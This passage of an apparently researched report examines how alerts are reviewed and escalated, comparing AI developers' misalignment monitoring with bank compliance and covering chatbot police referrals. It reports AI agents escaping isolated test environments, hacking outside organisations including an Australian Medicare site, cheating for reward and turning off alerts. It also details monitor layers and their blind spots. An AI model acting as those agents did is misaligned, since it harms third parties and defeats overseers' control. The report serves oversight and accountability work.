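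These gaps matter because incidents can happen outside office hours. June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 and July 19 were Sundays. The last alert arrived at about 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Those alerts came from security tools, and separate on-call staff may handle them. But if the limits that Diario TI describes apply to evaluations, a misalignment monitor that detected a similar escape on a Saturday might not page anyone until Monday.

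### The cost of stopping for nothing

OpenAI gives false alarms as the reason for limiting round-the-clock pages. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 monitored tasks a day and 0.5% of them produce a false page. If each of those 100 pages takes the full 30 minutes to settle, responders would spend 50 hours a day on them, which would require slightly more than two people on duty at all times. So many false pages would probably also cause alert fatigue.

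Under a pause-by-default rule, an alert that nobody has time to review stops the work, whereas at a bank the payments go out anyway. The advantage is that managers notice a shortage of reviewers at once, but they also have a strong incentive to raise the alert threshold or reduce coverage. US Bank capped its alerts to match its staff, and an AI developer could do the same to protect its schedule. The research team whose work a pause interrupts should therefore not control the threshold.

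Whether a false stop is worth its cost depends on what the alert is about. If a two-hour pause costs $10,000 in idle computers and staff time, and one alert in 200 is real, the developer spends about $2 million on false stops for each real alert. That could be reasonable to prevent agents from breaking into another company, but not to catch an agent that skipped a few software tests. A firm can reserve stops for a short list of severe events and send all other alerts to an ordinary review queue.

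The developer can also make each stop less disruptive by pausing only the agent that triggered the alert and saving its state, so that it can continue from the same point if the alarm proves false. But agents that share a task or a communication channel should stop together, because in July one agent could use what another had found.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to a model capable of long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had not captured. The company then added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task. The monitor can pause a single session and alert the user, who may let the work continue after examining it, so a false stop does little harm. But the user wants the task finished, and an evaluation that runs overnight may have no user watching it, so someone else should approve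 the restart after a severe alert.

Broad pauses are much more expensive than short stops. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, and wrote that meeting its new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports another pause, which lasted 11 days and ended on October 1. A firm comparing the cost of many short stops with that of none should include the chance of a long pause later.

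Monitoring AI agents uses computing power even when it never stops one. In August, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored (running models, as opposed to training them), with large differences between workloads. The figure applies only to monitored inference, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats it as a 20% increase in computing overhead during development. An OpenAI spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the extra compute directly.

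OpenAI keeps the cost down by checking in stages, with four layers as of October:

- Small classifiers called activation probes inspect patterns inside the model while it runs.
- An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions.
- An investigating agent reads the longer history and can run code to examine the evidence.
- For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the agent's record with network logs and other outside data before deciding whether to alert a person.

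Most of the savings come from the probes. OpenAI sets them to flag activity liberally, and also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of what they do not flag. If the probes examined a million stretches of activity and flagged 4%, the reviewer would receive 88,000 instead of a million, made up of 40,000 flagged stretches and 48,000 from the random sample. Activity from the most advanced training runs and internal coding agents skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, which presumably costs more.

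The random sample adds little protection by itself. If the probes catch 80% of harmful activity, the sample raises the share that reaches the reviewer to 81%. It is mainly useful for showing what the probes miss, as below-threshold testing does for a bank. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

### What OpenAI's figures leave unmeasured

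OpenAI's best evidence for the new system comes from a training run in September, when a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The company reports that its monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models, the 11-day pause that ended in October. Unlike the June responders, the staff treated unauthorized internet access as a reason to stop. The case shows that the procedure can work, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

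OpenAI also ran the behaviour recorded in July through its new monitors. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The company believes this would have given responders time to intervene. According to Diario TI, nobody outside the company has published a validation of the result.

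The replay is a weak test of future performance, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the same incident, so they should catch it. By OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet on July 8, about 76 hours before the first data left Hugging Face. An alert some 30 hours before the breach would have come more than a day after the agents reached the internet. The monitors may have missed that earlier contact, or OpenAI may not count it as an escape.

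A replay cannot test how people respond to an alert either. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the breach, traced it to the right evaluation and let that evaluation continue. An additional alert on July 9 or 10 would have helped only if they had responded to it differently. The new pause rule makes a different response more likely, but the replay did not include people who had to decide within 30 minutes without knowing the outcome.

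The most important missing figure is the share of harmful behaviour that the monitors fail to flag. If a monitor catches a share d of real cases and has flagged n of them, it has missed about n(1 − d)/d. The same ten flagged cases could therefore mean about one missed case if the monitor catches 90%, or about ten if it catches half. OpenAI tests its monitors with past incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but published no detection rates in its October post.

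The March figures have the same problem, because the absence of top-level alerts could mean either that those coding sessions contained no serious misbehaviour or that the monitor missed it. OpenAI said that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with other incidents. That check is useful, but employees report only what they notice, so it is a weak test of whether the monitor catches behaviour that is hard for both people and software to see.

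The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that an outside review found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on July 21, and that the reviewers had not verified OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents had turned off alerts is another reason not to treat an absence of alerts as evidence of good behaviour.

Monitors also depend on a model's chain of thought, but Fortune cites research, some of it from the AI developer Anthropic, showing that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives or goals. OpenAI says it designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. When a monitor flags a training example, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged, because a penalty could teach the model to conceal the behaviour instead of stopping it.

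This policy protects the evidence, but it leaves the flagged example in training, so the model may still be rewarded for cheating. OpenAI found that such rewards had reinforced the behaviour behind the July incident. Someone therefore has to fix the task that rewarded cheating, and the alert is useful for alignment only if it reaches the team that can do so.

Newer models may be harder to monitor. The Stack quotes OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll calling GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most advanced released model, "an important decrease in monitorability". Comparing an agent's reasoning with network logs, as OpenAI's fourth layer does, provides some protection because the logs record what the agent did, regardless of how it explained itself.

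The AI models that help people investigate can also accept an agent's explanation too easily. Hjalmar Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis his team used was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning and was "very credulous". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the team as admitting that it could not be confident it would notice if its AI analyst had lied. The reviewers used AI because they could not have read all the material themselves in the time available. A responder with 30 minutes has the same problem on a smaller scale. The alert should therefore show the agent's actions and the relevant logs before the AI's summary, so that the responder can check the facts before reading the agent's explanation.

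### Anthropic's breaches came to light late

Missed cases can stay hidden for months. On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these evaluations to April, at least three months before the announcement.

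ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says the OpenAI incident prompted the admissions from Anthropic and Meta. That order of events would fit Anthropic finding the breaches in a search of old records better than through an alert at the time, but it does not prove this. If no alert existed, Anthropic needed wider monitoring or better detection, but if staff had seen alerts in April and dismissed them, it needed the same changes to escalation as OpenAI.

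Anthropic's public position on pauses also shifted during August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic considered its guardrails sufficient to prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On August 31, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These substantial stops address the risk of further breaches, but a developer still needs a way to learn about breaches it has already missed.

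One way to find what monitors missed is to search old records again whenever the monitors improve. OpenAI did this after July, using newer techniques to review the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during training that contributed to the model behind the breach. Regular searches on a random sample from every type of workload would give a developer a minimum estimate of what its monitors had missed. The estimate would still leave out anything the logs did not record or the newer monitor also failed to recognize.

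## Reporting flagged AI conversations and incidents to outside authorities

Some alerts require action that only an outside authority can take. A chatbot provider can close the account of a user who seems to be planning a shooting, but only the police can visit the user's home. An AI developer can stop an agent that broke into a government website, but only the agency that runs the site can repair it. The company then has to decide whether to tell the authority, how soon, and through which channel.

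### From flagged conversation to police referral

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how the company handled dangerous ChatGPT conversations in August of that year. If it detected a user planning to harm others, it sent the conversation to a small team that could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI said it "may" refer the case to the police. It did not refer users who threatened only to harm themselves, because it considered ChatGPT conversations uniquely private.

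OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), from April, describes a longer process:

1. Classifiers (models that sort content into categories), blocklists and other automated tools flag a conversation or account.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it.
3. For a serious violation, OpenAI bans the user, including any other accounts it can find. The user can appeal.
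4. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases.
5. If they find an "imminent and credible" risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its software and reviewers detect that the teenager may be in acute distress. In April, it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact who would receive similar notices.

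A bank's alerts go through much the same stages. The law determines which suspicions the bank must report and by when, whereas OpenAI wrote its own referral rule. Neither post gives a review deadline or the number of conversations flagged and referred, so an outsider can't tell how much time reviewers have for each case.

### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canadian police said 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, before killing herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 without telling the police.

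In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the Tumbler Ridge suspect's ChatGPT account and that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a police referral (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, they banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated telling the police after the suspect described gun violence in chats over several days.

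People read the alert and acted on it. Faster review or more reviewers would probably have led to the same decision, because the dispute is about the threshold OpenAI set for calling the police.

The requirement that danger be "imminent" mattered because the attack came about eight months after the ban. Even a reviewer who knew the date of the attack could have concluded in June that the danger was not imminent. The requirement works better for emergency calls, where officers must decide whether to go to a house that night, than for slowly developing threats, where police may have months to act.

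O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, to allow for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Under the new protocol, she wrote, the company would refer the account it banned in June. OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk, but it has changed what evidence reviewers accept for one. This leaves more to their judgement, so two reviewers could reach different decisions about the same chat.

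OpenAI had apparently begun revising its referral criteria well before the shooting, since O'Leary's letter of February 26 dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago". If the new criteria were already in use, rechecking recently banned accounts might have led to a referral in time. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that OpenAI was later asked to recheck its earlier flagged cases for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). A provider that loosens its referral rule should recheck past cases without being asked, starting with the most serious bans.

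The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, where she had a second account that OpenAI discovered only after her name became public and then gave to the police. A banned user who returns under another identity leaves behind the history that would make a new message look alarming. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat offenders and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

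Canadian officials were not satisfied with the commitments. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* quotes Solomon saying he had not seen "a detailed plan" for carrying them out. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation. Moon's (2026) *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging that it failed to notify the authorities. No court has ruled on the allegations.

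The public also can't judge the reviewers' decision, because OpenAI has not released the chats. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company refused to share them with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). An American journalist obtained some of them, and Vennavally-Rao (2026) writes in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the chatbot taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. If so, the reviewers may have seen only part of the evidence.

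### What the Raine family alleges

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 (*Raine v. OpenAI*) after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone who could help.

In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had got around its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The flag counts and the failure to respond remain allegations.

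Even if the counts are right, the flags in this case may not have been alerts as this report uses the term. Software can use a classifier's score to block a reply or show a hotline number without creating a record for a person to review. OpenAI's August 2025 description mentions human review only for threats to others. If self-harm scores never went to a reviewer, any failure would be in the system's design, since no employee would have had an alert to ignore.

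The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. One unsettled issue is whether ChatGPT is a product, subject to product liability law, or a "software based service", as OpenAI contends. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families were still in court in December over whether the law can hold the company responsible.

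### The cost of reporting more people

Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so the case for lowering the threshold for police referrals after Tumbler Ridge is less clear than it may seem. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot in a year and 50 of them will carry out a serious attack. The table compares two hypothetical referral rules.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
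|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Other users referred | 1 in 100,000 (5,000) | 1 in 10,000 (50,000) |
| Share of referrals that concern a future attacker | 1 in 126 | About 1 in 1,100 |

The looser rule finds five more attackers but adds 45,000 referrals, or 9,000 for each additional attacker. If the police spend four hours on each referral, they would need another 180,000 hours. That could be justified if they prevented five mass shootings, but they can do so only if officers recognize the danger and have legal grounds to act. Some of the 45,000 people might also benefit from a welfare check, and others would be novelists whose fiction was flagged.

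Reporting flagged conversations to authorities can harm innocent people. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told CityNews that he expected OpenAI's changes to lead to more wrongful flags. He pointed to parents whom automated systems had reported for photographing their child in the bath, and to travellers who struggled to get off no-fly lists. Storyboard18 describes fears of "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to someone's home. A prankster could cause this by typing threats into another person's account.

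Users also lose some privacy, even if OpenAI never refers them, because its employees may read what they wrote. Al-Sibai reported an angry public reaction when the company disclosed its referral policy in 2025. Some people who fear a police visit will stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot, including some whom it might have persuaded to seek help. The size of this effect is unknown, but the effect is a stronger argument against a very low referral threshold than against referring someone who described shootings over several days.

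Reports can also overload the people who receive them. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the government's 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, published a survey of 19 institutions in 2018. Among those that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The institute had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful, and the figure understates how much investigators use SARs, since they can search the database without contacting a bank. The survey still suggests that most SARs lead to no response that the bank can see.

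The CyberTipline, where US online companies must report child sexual abuse material they find, received 36.2 million reports in 2023, or about 99,000 a day. In a 2024 study, the Stanford Internet Observatory found that police struggled to decide which reports to pursue first, partly because many contained too little information. A company that sends every doubtful case to such a service shifts its backlog to the people who receive the reports.

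A provider can limit this by sending the police a case they can assess quickly, with the decisive messages, the user's likely location, the reason for concern and a person to call. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, which should help. The police could tell the provider which referrals were useful so that it can adjust its threshold. A provider could also follow up on worrying cases that fall short of a referral, for example by reviewing them again after 30 days and searching for new accounts. Someone must still decide how many wrongful visits are acceptable, which is a reason for legislators to help set the threshold. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has said that OpenAI will work with the province to seek a national standard.

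### Australia learned of a breach 83 days later

A developer has less reason to hesitate about reporting a break-in by its own agent, because telling the victim does not expose a user to suspicion. But on June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and the government did not hear about it until September.

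The agent was researching spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it began with ordinary requests for statistics and found a way in after the site denied it some information. It viewed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

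Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from emails and messages tabled in parliament. The dates below are Australian.

| Dates | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not documented the breach. |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the government. |
| September 10 to 11 | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unnoticed in a mailbox. |
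| September 11 to 15 | 4 days | The agency confirmed the flaw and took the site offline. |
| September 15 to 19 | 4 days | News of the breach had not reached the prime minister's office. |

OpenAI found the breach only when it searched old records after the Hugging Face incident. The search worked, but the 29-day delay that followed is harder to defend. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company explained the delay by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts".

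OpenAI did not need all the facts to send a first warning, because Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, could check the flaw itself. The agency confirmed it within five days of the email. Until then, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said AI had cut the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By that measure 29 days is a very long time, though most flaws presumably last longer than 10 hours before someone attacks.

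The company also chose a poor channel. It emailed an address where the public reports security problems, which staff checked daily, although Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier. The email described what the model had done and offered a briefing, but it called the matter a "security vulnerability", and such a mailbox probably receives many reports of vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited.

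Services Australia also added delays. It began validating the report only on Monday, September 14, after a weekend. It then rated the impact as low, which was fair for the data involved but did not reflect how unusual it was for an AI agent to hack a government site. Neither the prime minister's office nor Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the incident until September 19. A procedure for incoming reports needs a question about who or what caused the incident, so that an unfamiliar cause can raise the report's priority even when the damage is small.

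### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, along with six reports of earlier misbehaviour by its models. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company as calling its previous disclosures "ad hoc". One of the six incidents took place in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI reported it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

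Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports deadlines of six business days for incidents ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, with no fixed deadline for complex cases.

If the 12-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach from August 12, OpenAI would have published it by August 28, almost two weeks before it told Australia. But the track for complex cases includes those that may require notifying a third party, so a similar breach could still have no deadline, even though such incidents most need prompt notice.

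The framework's deadlines also concern publication, not telling the victim. Delaying publication makes sense because an unrepaired flaw becomes more dangerous once attackers know about it. OpenAI does not commit to strict publication timelines in its policy on flaws it finds in other organizations' software. Warning the victim privately carries little of that risk. A better rule would require a private warning within a day or two of a credible finding, followed by updates as the investigation continues.

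### Legal duties to report AI incidents

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set more formal duties, though none requires a provider to tell the police about a user's violent chats. The EU AI Act separates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, from high-risk systems used in areas like hiring or medical devices. The two state laws cover developers of the most advanced models.

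| Law | Start date | Reporting deadline | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Serious incidents "without undue delay" | Limited, because the duties attach to models on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Generally 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Covered once a company puts the system to its own use, but not during research and testing beforehand |
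| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days for critical safety incidents, 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Covered, with regular summaries to the state of the company's internal-use risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours for safety incidents | Covered, largely on California's model |

For high-risk systems, the EU law also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs for as long as customers use it. For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice defines "without undue delay" more exactly, allowing five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI has signed the code, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that one of the company's recent incidents, in which its agents filled a German wiki, fits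 neither category well.

The California law has a similar gap. It requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. Fortune (2026) reports that it defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, and the critical safety incidents it covers mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. An agent that reads aggregate statistics on a government server causes none of these, so the Medicare breach would probably not have triggered the 15-day reporting deadline, even though the law covers internal models.

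A reporting deadline also doesn't help with an incident that the developer hasn't noticed, since the clock usually starts when the developer discovers it. At OpenAI, the 54 days before August 12 would not have counted. In August, according to Fortune (2026), the company asked for the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, as well as reporting. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules and, until Congress passes them, state laws.

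In November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents by a fixed deadline and a new regulator that can impose penalties. The review found that no current law had been broken. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies can still choose whether to disclose incidents, and that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents.

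The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027 and has not decided how long the deadline will be. Companies that report promptly should receive some protection from penalties. That protection is useful because a developer that finds an old breach in its records is often the only one who knows about it, and a large fine for admitting it would discourage the developer from looking.

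## Testing whether alerts are really reviewed

Auditors, board members and regulators rarely watch anyone review an alert. They see records, and a careful review can leave the same record as a careless click: an analyst's name, a time and the word "closed". To tell the two apart, they have to compare the records with one another, re-examine some of the alerts, or plant test alerts whose correct outcome is known.

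### Why a count of closed alerts proves little

Compliance reports often give the number of alerts that a team closed. This number rises when analysts work harder, but it rises much faster when they stop examining the alerts. An analyst who reviews alerts for six hours a day can close 18 at 20 minutes each, or 360 at one minute each. Velocity Clearing closed more than 147,000 alerts without investigating them, and a chart of closures would have made its staff look productive.

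The count also does not show whether the decisions were right. According to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel (2023), Coinbase declared its backlog resolved without telling its regulator about the poor results of its own checks on the contractors' work.

### Six better measures and how they mislead

Other measures show more about how people review alerts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends tracking several for people who approve the actions of AI agents, including the age of the queue, the time a reviewer spends on each item and the share of items escalated. But staff can improve any of these figures without improving the reviews.

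The age of the oldest open alert shows whether the team has left any alerts unresolved for a long time. A manager can lower it in an afternoon by closing the oldest thousand alerts unread, or by moving them to another queue with a new start date. A high figure doesn't always mean neglect, because a complicated investigation may stay open for months with good reason. An auditor should ask for the ages of all open alerts, counted from the day the software created them, and check what happened to the oldest alerts in the previous report.

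The time spent on each alert is most useful for finding reviews that could not have happened. If an analyst closed 300 alerts in six hours, each took 72 seconds on average, which is enough for obvious duplicates but not for a suspected wash trade. A long time is weaker evidence of a review, because the clock keeps running while the analyst is away from the desk. The log of which records the analyst opened is better evidence. If a note says that two accounts have different owners, but the analyst never opened the ownership forms, the auditor should ask how the analyst knew.

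Auditors can use software to find identical closing notes in seconds and measure the share of alerts closed with a stock reason. A high share is a warning sign, although the same note may be appropriate for a thousand duplicate alerts. Once analysts know that auditors count repeated phrases, they can vary the wording or have a language model do it. Checking the facts in 50 notes against the account records is slower but much harder to defeat.

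**Differences between reviewers.** If two analysts are each randomly assigned 400 alerts from the same queue, and one escalates 2 while the other escalates 14, they probably apply different standards. With the same standard, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about once in 240 comparisons. The gap doesn't show whose standard is better. A team of 20 has 190 pairs, however, so one such gap would not be surprising even if everyone applied the same standard.

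Similar rates can be misleading too, because analysts may share a bad habit, as SpeedRoute's reviewers did. Giving several analysts the same 50 alerts, without telling them, shows whether they agree on individual cases, but someone still has to work out the right answers.

An auditor can check what share of alerts each analyst escalates. About one in 26 alerts at the example bank is true, so 400 alerts should include about 15 true ones. An analyst who escalates none of the 400 has almost certainly missed some. Setting a target for escalations would make things worse, because analysts could meet it by passing on weak cases. The auditor should therefore also count how many escalated alerts the next reviewer confirmed. If escalations double and confirmed cases stay the same, the analysts may just be leaving their decisions to the next reviewer.

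**Time from alert to action.** According to Willkie (2025), Block filed some SARs more than a year after the original alert. An average can hide delays like these if it covers only finished cases. If a firm acts on eight serious alerts after five days each and has done nothing about two others after 300 days, its average time to action is five days. The report should list the unfinished cases separately. It should also count only steps such as blocking an account or filing a SAR as action, not forwarding the alert to a committee.

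### Reviewing a sample of closed alerts again

A second review tests whether the decisions were correct. The auditor draws a random sample from all closed alerts, including those closed in bulk or by software, and gives the second reviewer the evidence without the first reviewer's conclusion. The auditor should count wrong decisions separately from poor notes, since the two need different remedies.

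A sample of closed alerts can contain no mistakes even when other closures are wrong. If a share p of all closures are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains no mistakes is about (1 − p)^n. For an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, that chance is about 5%. An auditor who finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen closures can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean nearly 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 closures.

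Missed crimes can be rarer than that. Suppose the example bank installs a filter that closes 70% of its 20,780 monthly alerts, including 5% of the 800 true ones. The filter closes 14,546 alerts a month, and 40 of them, or one in 364, are true cases. A sample of 300 closed alerts has about a 44% chance of containing none of these cases. The auditor could therefore report no errors while the bank missed 40 true cases a month.

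The table shows what larger samples achieve, at 20 minutes per alert.

| Closures sampled | Highest plausible error rate if the sample contains no mistake | Mistakes this allows in 100,000 closures | Chance of finding none of the filter's 40 missed cases | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 | 76% | 33 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 44% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 | 6% | 333 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | Under 0.1% | 1,000 |

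A bank can also spread the sampling over time. If it samples 300 closures every month, it will on average find the first missed case in the second month. By then the filter will have closed about 70 true cases, so the plan is reasonable for minor billing errors but poor for payments to terrorists.

A risk-weighted sample includes more of the closures most likely to be wrong. Suppose 24 of the 40 missed cases are among the 1,455 alerts where the filter's confidence was lowest, and 16 are among the other 13,091. If the auditor samples 200 from the smaller group and 100 from the larger one, the chance of finding no missed case falls from 44% to about 3%. The review still takes 100 hours.

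The auditor then has to weight the results. Each missed case in the smaller group's sample represents about seven in that group, while each one in the larger group's sample represents about 131. If the auditor finds three missed cases in the smaller group's sample, the estimate for that group is about 22. Without weighting, three missed cases in the full sample of 300 would suggest about 145 across all the closures, which is far too many.

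Finding no mistakes in a sample of 100 from the larger group proves little, because the error rate could still be 3%, or about 390 missed cases. Risk weighting is therefore better at finding mistakes than at showing that few remain. It is also poor at finding the filter's high-confidence mistakes, because they are in the group the auditor samples least.

These figures hold only if the second reviewer recognizes every mistake. If the second reviewer catches only 80%, finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.25%, instead of 1%. If both reviewers learned the same bad rule, the second may miss far more than 20% of mistakes, so some of the second reviewers should come from outside the team.

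### Planting alerts with a known answer

True cases are rare, so checking a random sample mostly confirms that harmless alerts were harmless. Seeded test alerts avoid this problem because they are artificial cases added to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and afterward notifies the screener that the image was added.

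The easiest way to build a test case is to start with a real case that investigators have already resolved. The tester changes the names, dates and amounts but keeps the pattern that made the case suspicious. The customer also needs a believable history in every system an analyst might check, because an account with no past transactions would reveal the test. The set should include both obvious and difficult cases. It should also include harmless cases that look suspicious, because otherwise an analyst who escalates everything would get a perfect score.

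Someone outside the review team keeps the list of seeded alerts. If an analyst escalates a test, that person has to intercept it before anyone files a SAR about an invented customer or blocks a real customer. The same person removes the tests from the firm's statistics. Analysts should know that the firm uses seeded alerts, and should learn the right answer soon after each decision. If a single miss leads to punishment, they will have a reason to hunt for tests instead of reviewing alerts.

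The number of seeded alerts a firm needs depends on the catch rate it wants to demonstrate. If a team catches all of 30 seeded alerts, the firm can be 95% confident that the team catches at least 90% of cases like them. To show a catch rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the team must catch 59 without a miss, and to show at least 99%, it must catch 299. If the team catches 80 out of 100, its true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%.

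With 40 analysts, 100 seeded alerts a month would give each analyst about 30 a year. The monthly total is enough to judge the team, but 30 a year is too few to rank individual analysts. An analyst who catches 24 of 30 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 61% to 92%.

Seeded alerts become an unreliable test when reviewers learn to recognize them. Round amounts, odd customer names or a new batch on the first Monday of each month could reveal them, and colleagues can warn one another. Suppose reviewers recognize 40% of the seeded alerts and escalate all of these, but escalate only 70% of the rest. The firm would record a catch rate of 82%, while the rate for real cases would be 70%.

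To check whether analysts can recognize test alerts, the tester can show experienced analysts pairs of one real and one test alert and ask which is the test. If they are right much more than half the time, the tests need to look more like real alerts. Analysts may also be recognizing the tests if they catch most of them while second reviews keep finding missed cases among ordinary closed alerts.

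Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past cases. Reviewers with enough time and resources first establish the right answer for each case, and the tester then measures how many of the same cases people catch under their normal workload. The comparison shows how much the workload affects decisions, but replayed cases, like all seeded alerts, cover only the kinds of failure the firm already knows about.

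### Limiting each reviewer's load

Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer, set by risk level and time period. When the work exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. For example, three reviewers who can each examine 18 serious actions a day have a combined limit of 54. If AI agents request approval for 80, the other 26 wait. Unlike US Bank's alert caps, this limit delays the activity rather than reducing the alerts. It suits AI agents better than payments, which may already have gone out.

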